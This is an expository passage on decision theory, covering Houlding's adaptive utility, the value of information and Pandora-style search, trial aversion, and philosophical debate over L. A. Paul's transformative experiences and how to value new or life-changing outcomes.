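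Houlding assumes that θ has a true value, which the agent can't choose. This fits most easily with the view that utility measures an attitude behind the agent's choices. Someone who thinks utility only summarises choices could take θ to describe how the agent would choose after enough experience.

### Learning and changing

The agent revises her beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, like any other beliefs. A single banana may mislead her, perhaps because it is under-ripe. Suppose it gives her the right impression four times in five. If her first banana seems good, the probability that she likes bananas rises from 0.5 to

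(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

A banana's adaptive utility is now 0.8, so she should switch from apples. Cyert and DeGroot also considered cruder evidence, where the agent notices only whether an outcome was better or worse than she expected.

In this theory her tastes stay the same while her beliefs about them change. Other theories let tastes change through habit, age or earlier consumption. Both kinds of change can look the same to an observer, who sees only that a woman who used to buy apples now buys bananas. If she is only learning, her present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, so if she expected to rate bananas more highly next week, she should already rate them more highly today. But tastes can change in a direction she knows in advance. The hungry shopper in the last section, for example, could have known that she would value tomorrow's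 sandwich less after lunch.

Cyert and DeGroot suggested that fads occur because consumers revise their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that the tastes themselves change. The theory also can't easily describe the people who came to enjoy ice cream or music more, or less, over a week of repetition, unless they were partly discovering a taste they already had.

### One choice and the Allais paradox

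If the woman buys fruit only once, she should take the apple, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. She would do the same if she knew that a banana was worth 0.5 to her. The average of several utility functions is itself a utility function, so in any single choice, an agent who is unsure of her tastes chooses as she would if she knew she had the average tastes.

This is a problem for Cyert and DeGroot's claim that the Allais paradox results from assuming that utility is fixed. In the paradox, many people take $2,400 for certain in one choice and gamble on $2,500 in another, although no single utility function fits both choices. If people learned something about their tastes between the two choices, both could be rational.

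Houlding rejects this explanation. Nobody receives any money between the choices, so people would have to learn about their preferences merely by being offered two lotteries. He thinks people fail to see what their choices imply. Cyert and DeGroot did believe an offer could have such an effect. In one of their examples, a woman selling her house gets an offer at her asking price and then no longer wants to sell at that price. An offer might make someone think harder, but that wouldn't explain why so many people shift the same way. If their original estimates were accurate on average, some should discover that they value $2,400 more than they thought, and others less. Adaptive utility therefore does little to explain the paradox, whether or not Houlding is right about its cause.

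### Why a sequence is different

Now suppose that the woman buys fruit on two days, and that she can tell from one banana whether she likes them. Two apples are worth 1.2. If she starts with a banana, the first day is worth 0.5 on average. If she likes it, she has another banana on the second day, worth 1. If she doesn't, she has an apple, worth 0.6. The second day is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average, and the total is 1.3. If she had been certain that a banana was worth 0.5, she would have eaten apples on both days.

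Waiting to try the banana doesn't help. An apple followed by a banana is worth only 1.1, because she has no later lunch at which to use what she learns.

With more days, a smaller chance of liking bananas is enough. Over n days, starting with a banana is better if she thinks the probability that she likes them is greater than 3/(3 + 2n). This threshold is 43% for two days, 13% for ten and about 5% for thirty. Houlding uses slightly different numbers but reaches the same general conclusion that, given enough days, she should try a banana first unless she is certain she won't prefer them.

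The difference between the two plans comes from the value of information, which is the expected utility of the agent's best plan if she will have the information minus that of her best plan without it. Here it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the second day. The first banana is worth 0.5 as food and 0.2 as information, for a total of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the apple. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information.

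Less reliable information is worth less. If the first banana gives the right impression only four times in five, and each banana is valued at its average worth to her, starting with a banana is worth 1.2 over two days, the same as eating apples. Over three days, starting with a banana is again better, at about 1.92 compared with 1.8 for apples.

The chance to learn can also favour the familiar option. In another of Houlding's examples, the owner of an unreliable machine doesn't know how much the breakdowns will bother her. She expects to lose about 0.51 in each of three periods if she keeps it. She can replace it with a perfect machine for 1.5 now, 1 in the second period or 0.5 in the third. If she could learn nothing about her tastes, she should replace it at once, because every other plan has an expected loss slightly above 1.5. But suppose that after one period with the old machine she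 will know whether the breakdowns were better or worse than she expected. She should then keep it for the first period and replace it only if they were worse, which reduces her expected loss to about 1.4.

The prospect of learning about one's tastes can affect the first choice if that choice produces the information or limits later options. Cyert and DeGroot said that it can do so even if the same information will arrive whatever one chooses. Houlding calls this a mistake. He is right about the fruit: if a friend will tell the woman tomorrow whether she would like bananas, she has no reason to eat one today. But his correction is too general, because it fails for the machine. If the machine's owner were going to learn her tastes after one period whatever she did, she should still delay replacing it, because replacing it now would leave her unable to use what she learned.

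Information about outcomes can become more valuable as someone becomes surer of her own utility function. Suppose she must pick one of two sealed lunch boxes, one containing soup and the other salad. In one of her candidate utility functions, soup is worth 1 and salad 0, and in the other the values are reversed. If the candidates are equally likely, knowing which box is which is worth nothing to her. If she were sure of her tastes, it would be worth 0.5. Houlding shows that greater certainty can also make information less valuable. Suppose instead that both lunches are worth 1 in the first candidate, while soup is worth 0 and salad 2 in the second. The value of knowing which box is which then equals the probability of the second candidate, so it falls as she becomes surer that she doesn't care which lunch she gets.

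To find the best plan in any of these problems, the agent starts with her last choice and works backwards, deciding what she would do after every possible history. Even in Houlding's example of a firm making three decisions about a product with two kinds of fault, there can be 10,000 histories before the final decision. He considers computation the greatest obstacle to using the theory in practice.

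### Paying to inspect the options

Sometimes an agent can pay to find out what an option is worth before committing to it. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which the agent faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value. Each box has a cost to open. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

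Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, which solves

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting any shortfall as zero. If she already had a prize worth z, she would be indifferent between stopping and opening this one box. The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

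Suppose tasting a banana before choosing her lunch lowers the woman's utility by 0.1. Then 0.1 = 0.5 × (1 − z), so z is 0.8. This is higher than the apple's 0.6, so she should taste the banana. If tasting lowers her utility by 0.2, z falls to 0.6 and she is indifferent, which agrees with the value of information found earlier.

Jones can use the same rule. His revised estimates were 7.4 for the sedan and 6.25 for the convertible, with variances of 0.8 and 3. Suppose the dealer requires buyers to hire a car for a weekend before buying it, at a cost of 0.1, and Jones learns from the weekend exactly what that car is worth to him. The reservation values are then about 8.15 for the sedan and 8.30 for the convertible. He should therefore hire the convertible first, although he would buy the sedan if he had to choose today.

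The convertible comes first because Jones knows less about it. If it is worse than he expects, he can try the sedan, so it doesn't matter how much worse it is. Only a result good enough to end the search gives him a reason to start there. Weitzman illustrates this with a firm choosing between two technologies, alpha and omega:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | one period | two periods |
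| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Expected value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and has a higher expected value. But at an interest rate of 10% per period, the best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha.

The rule depends heavily on Weitzman's assumptions. One is that the contents of one box reveal nothing about another, whereas a woman who dislikes bananas may also expect to dislike plantains. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of rules for learning during the search. Another assumption is that nobody collects a prize until the search ends. The woman who eats a banana for lunch gets its value, good or bad, while she is still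 exploring. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) notes that problems in which every prize counts have features of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. (Exploration becomes harder still when several players are learning at once.)

### Reluctance to try things

In practice, many people stick to what they know. Houlding calls some of this behaviour trial aversion. An agent is trial-averse about an outcome if its utility at the average state of mind is higher than its adaptive utility:

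u(r|E[θ]) > E[u(r|θ)]

Suppose a person choosing between an apple and a banana is unsure of her own tastes, which depend on a parameter θ that is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. She prefers apples if θ is 1, is indifferent if it is 2 and prefers bananas if it is 3. An apple is worth 1. If a banana is worth ln(θ/2) + 1, its average utility is about 0.9, so she takes the apple even though she would be indifferent if θ were 2, its average value. If a banana is worth θ − 1, its average utility is 1 and she has no preference.

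The definition of trial aversion resembles that of risk aversion, in which an agent prefers a sum of money to a gamble with the same average payout. But money has natural units, while the numbers θ attached to states of mind are often arbitrary. Relabelling each state of mind with the utility of a banana in that state would make the trial aversion disappear without changing any choice. The concept is therefore informative only when θ measures something with its own scale.

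Houlding speculates that people become more trial-averse as they get older. A simpler explanation is that older people expect fewer occasions to use what they learn. An agent has a higher threshold for trying a banana when choosing two lunches than when choosing thirty, even if its tastes are the same.

Erdem and Keane (1996) made the best-known attempt to find this kind of learning in real purchases, in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. According to Houlding, they used three years of US data on detergent purchases, including daily records from 3,000 households in two test markets. They assumed that shoppers were unsure about each brand's qualities and revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using noisy evidence from advertisements and from using the detergent. In one version of the model, shoppers bought whatever seemed best at the time, while in the other they also considered how a purchase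 would help them choose later.

The forward-looking version fitted the data slightly better. Erdem and Keane also estimated that shoppers disliked uncertainty about brands, which discouraged them from buying unfamiliar ones. *Learning Models*, a later review, credits their model with accounting for both the value of information and loyalty to brands.

This is only limited support for adaptive utility. The advantage of the forward-looking version was small, and the shoppers were uncertain about the detergents, not about their own tastes. A household that knows how much it cares about faded colours may still need to find out whether a brand fades them. In Houlding's theory, an agent could know everything about the detergent and still not know how much she would like it. These two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart from purchase records alone, since in both cases people try a product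 and then either buy it again or don't.

### Putting the candidates on one scale

Every calculation with adaptive utility assumes that the candidates are commensurable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes each utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Houlding gives an example with two equally likely candidates that disagree about options A and B:

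| | First candidate | Second candidate | Average | Second candidate times three | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the original numbers, the agent should choose B. Multiplying the second candidate utility function by three changes none of the preferences it represents, even over gambles, but she should then choose A. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either version.

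Researchers often choose the scale of a utility function by convention. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) says that utility functions must have the same zero and scale to be compared, and then assumes that those in its database do. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes preferences by a list of weights and scales them in two ways, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The choice between these doesn't matter when the aim is to find one set of preferences, because both versions rank outcomes identically, but it would matter if someone averaged several candidates. Suppose one candidate puts all the weight on the first of two attributes, and the other weights both equally. In their average, the first attribute has three times the weight of the second if each candidate's weights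 add up to 1, and about 2.4 times if their squares do.

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier (2003) looked for a better justification. He considered software that has to choose for a user whose utility function it doesn't know. "Expected expected utility" is his name for the average that Houlding calls adaptive utility, in which one expectation is over outcomes and the other is over utility functions. His solution requires every candidate utility function to have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, a condition he calls extremum equivalence. Every candidate assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst.

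Every other utility is then equivalent to a chance of the best outcome, as with the traveller's holidays. If the agent thinks an outcome's utility is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, she can treat the outcome as a two-stage lottery. The first stage picks 0.8 or 0.4, and the second gives her the best outcome with that probability. Her overall chance of the best outcome is 60%.

Houlding objects that candidate utility functions often differ on which outcome is best. If apples and bananas are the only outcomes, the best fruit under one candidate may be the worst under the other. Adding outcomes that both candidates rank at the extremes, such as a favourite dinner and going hungry, would give them the same best and worst outcomes. But this still assumes that the difference between the extremes is equally large under both candidates, and an agent may be unsure how much she cares as well as what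 she prefers.

Houlding therefore asks only for a best and a worst combination of an outcome and a state of mind, which get the utilities 1 and 0. The agent then compares the best and worst outcomes in each candidate with gambles between these two combinations, and her answers fix that candidate's scale. In his example, a patient must choose a treatment. Let t be the speed of recovery and s the mildness of the side effects, each from 0 to 1. She may care only about speed, with utility t, or about both equally, with utility (s + t)/2. Suppose that full marks on both would be worth 1 if she cares only about speed, but 0.7 if she cares about both, and that zero marks on both would be worth 0 and 0.2. The second candidate then becomes

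0.2 + 0.5 × (s + t)/2

(Houlding prints 0.3 and 0.4 in place of 0.2 and 0.5, but those numbers don't fit the patient's answers.)

The choice of method can change which treatment she should have. Suppose the candidates are equally likely, and she can have a fast, harsh treatment (t = 0.7, s = 0) or a slow, mild one (t = 0.4, s = 1). Both candidates have the same best and worst results, so Boutilier's method applies. It ranks the slow treatment higher, at 0.55 against 0.525 for the fast one. Houlding's scale ranks the fast treatment higher, at about 0.54 against 0.475.

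It isn't clear that anyone could answer the questions Houlding's scale depends on. The patient has to compare a mild treatment, received as someone who cares about side effects, with a gamble in which she would be someone who doesn't. Nobody can offer her this gamble, because she can't choose her state of mind. Houlding replies that standard decision theory also relies on hypothetical choices, since it requires complete preferences over options that nobody will ever offer. That is true, but an ordinary hypothetical choice doesn't change her tastes. Here she has to compare lives with different tastes, and neither candidate utility function covers that comparison. She needs further preferences to make it, and she may be just as unsure of those. Houlding admits that to answer such questions for every outcome, she would have to know even more about her preferences than the standard theory requires,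 which would remove much of the reason for using adaptive utility. He therefore asks her only about each candidate's extremes. An agent who can't answer even those questions could give up complete preferences and rule out only the options that are clearly worse, but she might then have several options left and no way to choose among them.

The difficulty is smaller when the agent's uncertainty is narrow. The woman buying fruit knows what an apple is worth to her and what going hungry is like, and neither depends on whether she likes bananas. Any two such outcomes that differ in value can set the scale for every candidate utility function. She also has a common scale if pleasantness is all she cares about and she is unsure only how pleasant an experience will be, because experienced utility has a natural zero and its intensities can be compared. Neither solution works if the unfamiliar outcome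 might change how much everything else matters to her, as having a child might.

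## Can an experience be valued before one has had it?

A woman who has never had a child can't use memory to judge what having one would be worth to her. The experience may also change what she cares about, so that she would judge it differently afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences. The first feature makes it doubtful that the woman can assign the outcome a utility in advance. Even if she can, the second may make her utilities after the choice conflict with those she had before it.

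### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers people who decide whether to have a child in what she takes to be the ordinary way, by imagining what it would be like for them. She argues that they can't choose rationally on that basis, whichever option they choose:

1. Nobody can know what some experiences are like without having had them.
2. The value of such an outcome to the agent depends largely on what it is like.
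3. So she can't know its value beforehand, even approximately.
4. To compare her options by expected utility, she needs a value for every outcome.
5. So she can't choose rationally on the basis of what the experience would be like.

In Paul's small example, a visitor to Australia must choose between toast with marmalade and toast with Vegemite, a salty spread. She has never tasted anything like Vegemite, and she cares only about the taste. Rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown don't help her. One of them, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner can use it to order a plain steak instead of an unusual seafood dish, because she knows what bad seafood is like. The visitor can't use it, because she doesn't know how bad Vegemite could be. She could list two outcomes, "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", but Paul says she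 would still need to know how intense the pleasure or disgust would be.

Paul's larger example is parenthood. She thinks that creating and caring for one's own child is unlike any other experience, and that its value could be high or low enough to outweigh everything else. Someone might guess that value correctly beforehand, but she would have no rational basis for the guess. Paul doesn't conclude that people should or shouldn't have children. She also doesn't deny that they can choose rationally on other grounds, as people once did when they needed an heir or more help on the farm.

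The argument depends on utility being a real psychological quantity that the agent consults when she deliberates. If a utility function only summarises her preferences, she has no such quantity to consult, and consistent preferences are enough to make her rational. The philosopher John Collins argued that Paul must also take utilities to be facts over and above preferences. *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate, reports Paul's reply that someone who can't grasp what an outcome is like has no real preferences about it either.

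### How much can one know beforehand?

Several critics think that prospective parents know more than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) that bringing up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar case from experiences such as babysitting and raising a cat. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about the predictable circumstances of parenthood are enough for a rational decision, since many people already know how it feels, for example, to be short of money and sleep.

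Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can still use partial knowledge to predict whether they will like it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, like soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. Someone who has hated all of these will probably hate Vegemite.

Paul replies to Harman that a person who has had similar enough experiences may already know what parenthood is like, in which case it won't be transformative for her. This reply preserves the first premise but leaves open how many prospective parents the argument applies to. The argument fits best when nothing in a person's past is similar, as when someone blind from birth considers an operation that would let him see.

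A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), cited by Villiger, found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This suggests that novelty adds less difficulty than Paul supposes, but it doesn't justify confidence in the predictions, since people often predict badly even in familiar cases. The disagreement between current and former colostomy patients shows that even having had an experience doesn't guarantee a settled valuation.

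### How much does the feeling matter?

Paul's second premise would be false if people could reasonably choose on other grounds and give little weight to what the experience feels like. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, worked out how little. In their example, a woman deciding whether to have a child gives a weight of 0.4 to what her partner wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what it would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and the options are financially equal. Without the feeling, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and remaining childless scores 0.175. Even if the feeling counted entirely in favour of remaining childless, that option would reach only 0.425. She can therefore rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like. In this model, not knowing the feeling prevents a ranking in every case only if the feeling has at least half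 the total weight.

Reuter and Messerli then asked people online to weigh six considerations in imaginary decisions, such as whether to become a parent or a vampire. They found that the value of the experience itself often played only a minor role. This is good evidence against Paul's description of how people ordinarily decide, but weaker evidence that people are right to give the experience so little weight. By giving the feeling a weight of 0.25, the woman has put a limit on how good or bad it could be, and Paul claims she can't know that limit. Villiger agrees with Paul, arguing that an unknown felt value can always outweigh the known ones.

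It seems that a person can sometimes rationally choose an experience without knowing what it will be like. Many trans people, for example, suffer from severe depression before they transition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher McKinnon's argument that such a person can rationally choose to transition, even without this knowledge, because the alternative is so bad.

### Knowing the value without knowing the experience

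Dougherty and colleagues mainly object to the inference that someone who does not know what an experience is like does not know its value. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet, in which customers have an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands of people have been in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Entry is free. A newcomer has no idea what will happen inside, but she has excellent evidence that she will value it, so it is rational for her to go in.

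Extreme pain is a real example of an experience that can be valued before one has had it. People who have never been tortured don't know what torture is like, but they know enough to refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars. They can learn about its value from what victims say and do. Similarly, anyone watching a dog chase a ball along a beach can see that it is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

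These examples show that the step does not hold in general. Dougherty and colleagues add that the argument, if sound, would apply to almost every decision. A woman who accepts a first date has a small chance of becoming a parent as a result. If she can't assign a utility to parenthood, she can't calculate the expected utility of going on the date.

Parenthood differs from the Mystery Closet because the evidence is mixed. Paul cites sociological surveys in which no group of parents reported better overall emotional well-being than people without children, though some psychological studies found that fathers were more satisfied with their lives. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of the statistics. Paul finds this decision "bizarre" because she thinks Sally has ignored her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues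 reply that Sally has not ignored them, because she wants to be happy and has received evidence about whether a child would make her happy.

The reliability of testimony about an experience depends on who gives it. Harman considers the worry that parents confuse being glad that their children exist with having better lives because of them. She accepts that parents can reasonably be glad of a child who has made their own lives worse, but thinks it is still generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply take 50% as her own chance of finding birth miraculous. Prospective parents may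 also differ from the average in ways nobody has yet identified.

### Treating the unknown value as ordinary uncertainty

If testimony gives someone probabilities for how much she will value an experience, she can use them to calculate expected utility. Pettigrew proposes this in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, where he divides each state of the world into finer states that also specify the agent's utility function. The method has the same form as adaptive utility.

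His example is a bet on a coin. Heads wins a piece of toast with Vegemite, and tails loses £1. Suppose that not betting has a utility of 0 and losing £1 has a utility of −1. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that Vegemite is worth 3 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −2.

| | Heads, and she likes Vegemite | Heads, and she dislikes it | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
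| Bet | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bet has an expected utility of 1.05 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.25, so she should take it.

Paul's question about intensity is now about where the 3 and the −2 come from. Pettigrew replies that the agent only needs to consider possible numbers, which she can do without knowing what Vegemite tastes like. That is true, but she can't learn how likely each number is from a survey in which people say they "like" or "dislike" Vegemite. She would learn more from how much people who have tried it would pay to have it again or to avoid it, because she already knows what a pound is worth to her. This works less well for parenthood, which may change what a pound is worth to her.

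Collins objects to Pettigrew's kind of answer for another reason. He thinks decision theory should leave room for rational neophobia, a reluctance to try something because it is unknown. Once the agent averages over her possible utilities, an unfamiliar taste with an average of 1.5 is exactly as good as a familiar taste worth 1.5. She can't justify preferring the familiar taste by citing a dislike of risk, since von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already reflect her attitude to risk.

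Collins suggests that the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory of indeterminate utilities might do better. Levi applied it to conflicts of value and to the Allais paradox. The agent has a set of utility functions that she regards as permissible, and she doesn't average them. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one function in the set. If several options are admissible, she can use a further test, such as comparing their worst cases.

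Suppose marmalade is worth 0.6 to the visitor, and the permissible values for Vegemite run from 0 to 1. Both choices are admissible, because some of her utility functions put Vegemite above marmalade and others put it below. If she compares the worst cases, she chooses marmalade. But someone who gave Vegemite a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth 0 would have to choose it, because its average value is 0.7.

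This makes neophobia rational, but the worst-case test makes it hard to overcome. If the visitor is staying for thirty breakfasts, eating marmalade every day is worth 18. Trying Vegemite once could reduce the total to 17.4, so she never tries it, however long she stays. An agent who averaged her utilities would try it even if she thought she probably wouldn't like it, as with the banana. The visitor could drop the worst-case test, but then the theory permits both options and gives her no way to choose between them.

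An agent's utilities for parenthood may be indeterminate because her evidence is conflicting and incomplete, rather than because she has never been a parent. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Everyone knows what toothpaste is, but it is still hard to give a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

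### Authenticity and discovery

Paul accepts that testimony can supply the missing value in a calculation, but she objects that relying on it makes the decision less authentic. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she says that we want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves", by assessing our preferences from our own point of view. She compares someone who relies on statistics about other people with someone who obeys a group without sharing its values.

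Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. Suppose he reads a survey in which 70% of people gave parenthood a high utility, and takes 70% as the probability that he will do the same. If he then learned that these people disagreed with him about everything else, he would abandon the figure. He uses their answers to find out about himself, whereas someone who obeys the group replaces her own utilities with the group's. Dougherty and colleagues add that a decision can be "first-personal" because the agent imagines the outcome, or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. They think authenticity is connected to one's own desires but not to imagination.

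Paul allows an exception that weakens her position. As Villiger explains, Paul thinks a person can authentically refuse heroin without being able to imagine its effects, because science shows so clearly that it would be bad for them. If a choice based on very good evidence from other people can be authentic, the problem with the evidence about parenthood must be its quality, and better surveys would reduce that problem.

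Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. A person who can't tell whether parenthood would be good or bad for her can still ask whether she wants to find out what it is like. Paul (2019) describes this in *Reply to Symposiasts* as a choice about whom to become. Someone who authentically chooses to have children wants to discover a new self, and someone who authentically decides against it wants to remain who she is, even if experts predict she would be happier as a parent.

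A new parent learns what parenthood is like when it is too late to choose otherwise, so the discovery has to be valuable for its own sake. Trying a banana for the first time is different, because knowing how it tastes can help a person decide what to eat later.

Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this solution. If the unknown feeling can outweigh every other consideration, Paul needs to explain why it can't outweigh the value of discovery too. It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. The agent can't know this value in advance if it consists in how the new experience feels; otherwise, it seems no more adequate a basis for choice than the other unfelt values that Paul considers insufficient. The value of discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a religious order. Paul says that such a person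 chooses to discover one life over the other, but this gives her no reason to prefer either. McQueen objects in *Choosing to be changed* that a person who considered only discovery would overlook her moral reasons and the commitments that make up her practical identity.

### Choosing for a self with different values

The second problem, that preferences change, remains even if the agent can predict everything. Dougherty and colleagues regard it as a separate and familiar difficulty that doesn't depend on the experience being new. In an easy case, a hungry shopper should buy the sandwich she will want tomorrow, because her present hunger won't affect how it tastes then. A prospective parent can't defer to her later self so readily, because her present values include views about how the rest of her life should go. In Paul's example, even if everyone who had a frontal lobotomy was content afterwards,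 that would be no reason to have one.

Pettigrew's proposal is to combine the agent's utilities at different times. He calls her utility function at a given moment her local utility function. The utility she should use in deciding is a weighted sum:

U(outcome) = β₁u₁(outcome) + β₂u₂(outcome) + … + βₙuₙ(outcome)

Here uᵢ is the local utility function she has at time i if that outcome occurs, and βᵢ is the weight she gives that function. She can give weight to her past, present and future selves.

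Suppose a woman who values time with friends more than time with family is deciding whether to adopt a child. Her priorities will reverse if she adopts and stay the same if she doesn't. For simplicity, this example includes only her present self and one later self.

| | Her present utilities | Her later utilities if she adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 3 | 8 |
| Don't adopt | 6 | 2 |

Let β be the weight of her present self and 1 − β the weight of her later self. Adopting is worth 3β + 8(1 − β), or 8 − 5β. Not adopting is worth 6, because her later self would then keep her present values. She should therefore adopt if β is less than 0.4. In a 2019 book, Pettigrew adds probabilities for cases where she is unsure how her preferences will change.

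The formula doesn't determine β. One suggestion is to give a later self less weight the more its values differ from one's present values. This would let a left-wing voter discount the opinions of the conservative she might become. But it would also let the woman reject adoption merely because parents have different priorities from hers, which Pettigrew thinks would be a mistake. He considers appealing to her second-order preferences, which concern what she wants to value, but these are likely to change too. She now wants to care most about friends, and as a parent she would want to care most about family.

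Another difficulty is that the choice can depend on where the later self's utility scale has its zero. Adding 2 to both of the later self's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent, but if β is 0.5, it raises the value of adopting from 5.5 to 6.5, above the 6 for not adopting. In adaptive utility, adding a constant to one candidate utility function raises the value of every option equally, so their ranking stays the same. Here the parent's utilities count towards only one of the options, so the two selves need a common zero as well as a common unit. Pettigrew's book proposes scaling utility functions to one another by matching intervals, which could provide a common unit but not a common zero.

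According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul doubts that people can make such comparisons reliably, and disputes over how patients rate their own health support this doubt. She also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests the person must balance, when the question is how the person can see such a future as their own.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already made a stronger claim than Paul's in 2006. She argued that big decisions are hard to revoke and alter the core beliefs and desires that make someone who she is, so that a different person emerges. She concluded that such decisions aren't subject to ordinary standards of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears losing his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to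 exist. If he is right, self-interest gives him no reason to care how happy the later landowner will be. But this can't be true of every change of values, since most people expect their values to change somewhat as they age and still save for retirement.

R. A. Briggs offers an alternative to weighting selves by their similarity to the present one. In Briggs's view, the preferences a person actually has during her life take priority over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, and her present preferences have no priority over her future ones. Suppose that if the woman adopts, she will have her present values for a fifth of her life and a parent's values for the rest. Her actual preferences would then favour adopting by 7 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8) to 2.8 (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2). If she doesn't adopt, she keeps her present values, which favour not adopting by 6 to 3. Her actual preferences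 would favour whichever option she chose, so she can't decide by asking which option they favour. She could compare the 7 with the 6, but only if both selves' utilities are already on a common scale.

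## Valuing outcomes that are new or not yet described

Someone who can name an outcome but hasn't experienced it can draw on her experience of similar things to value it. A woman deciding whether to have a child, for example, can ask parents about it and compare it with things she has done. A captain sailing into uncharted waters may meet with something nobody has ever thought of, so she can't ask about it or put it on a list of outcomes. When people haven't conceived of an outcome, they can only value a placeholder, such as "something else happens".

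### One more fruit

Adaptive utility needs a prior probability for each candidate utility function, and a person facing something new may have no basis for choosing these probabilities. Houlding and Coolen (2012), in *Nonparametric Predictive Utility Inference*, suggest a method for people whose prior information is extremely vague. In their example, a person has eaten five fruits, which are worth 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 to her on a scale from 0 to 1. She then comes across a fruit she has never tasted.

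The method assumes that the six fruits are exchangeable, which means that swapping their names would not have changed her expectations before she tasted any of them. Ignoring ties, the new fruit is then equally likely to take any of the six places in her ranking. The five known utilities divide the scale into six intervals, so the new utility has a one in six chance of falling in each.

Exchangeability doesn't determine where in a gap the utility will fall, so the method gives a range for the expected utility. If the new fruit is always at the bottom of its gap, its possible values are 0, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.375. If it is always at the top, they are 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which average about 0.542. With n known outcomes, the bounds are

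lower = (sum of known utilities) / (n + 1)

upper = (1 + sum of known utilities) / (n + 1)

Tasting the new fruit adds a sixth known utility and moves the bounds for any further new fruit. If it is worth 0.6, the next one has an expected utility between (2.25 + 0.6)/7 ≈ 0.407 and (3.25 + 0.6)/7 = 0.55. If it is worth only 0.1, the bounds fall to 0.336 and 0.479. The range narrows from 1/6 to 1/7 in both cases, because its width depends only on how many fruits she has tried.

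If she is choosing a single lunch and the only known fruit on offer is worth 0.35 or less, she should try the new one. If the 0.7 fruit is available, she should take that. A fruit worth 0.4 or 0.5 lies between the bounds, so she needs another rule. Houlding and Coolen consider two extreme ones. A pessimist compares lower bounds and assumes that each new utility will be at the bottom of its gap. An optimist compares upper bounds and assumes that it will be at the top. They apply both rules to three lunches in a row, with two new fruits available:

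| Value of the known fruit on offer | Pessimist, one lunch | Pessimist, three lunches | Optimist, one or three lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.35 | tries a new fruit | tries a new fruit | tries a new fruit |
| 0.4 | takes the known fruit | tries a new fruit | tries a new fruit |
| 0.5 | takes the known fruit | takes the known fruit | tries a new fruit |
| 0.7 | takes the known fruit | takes the known fruit | takes the known fruit |

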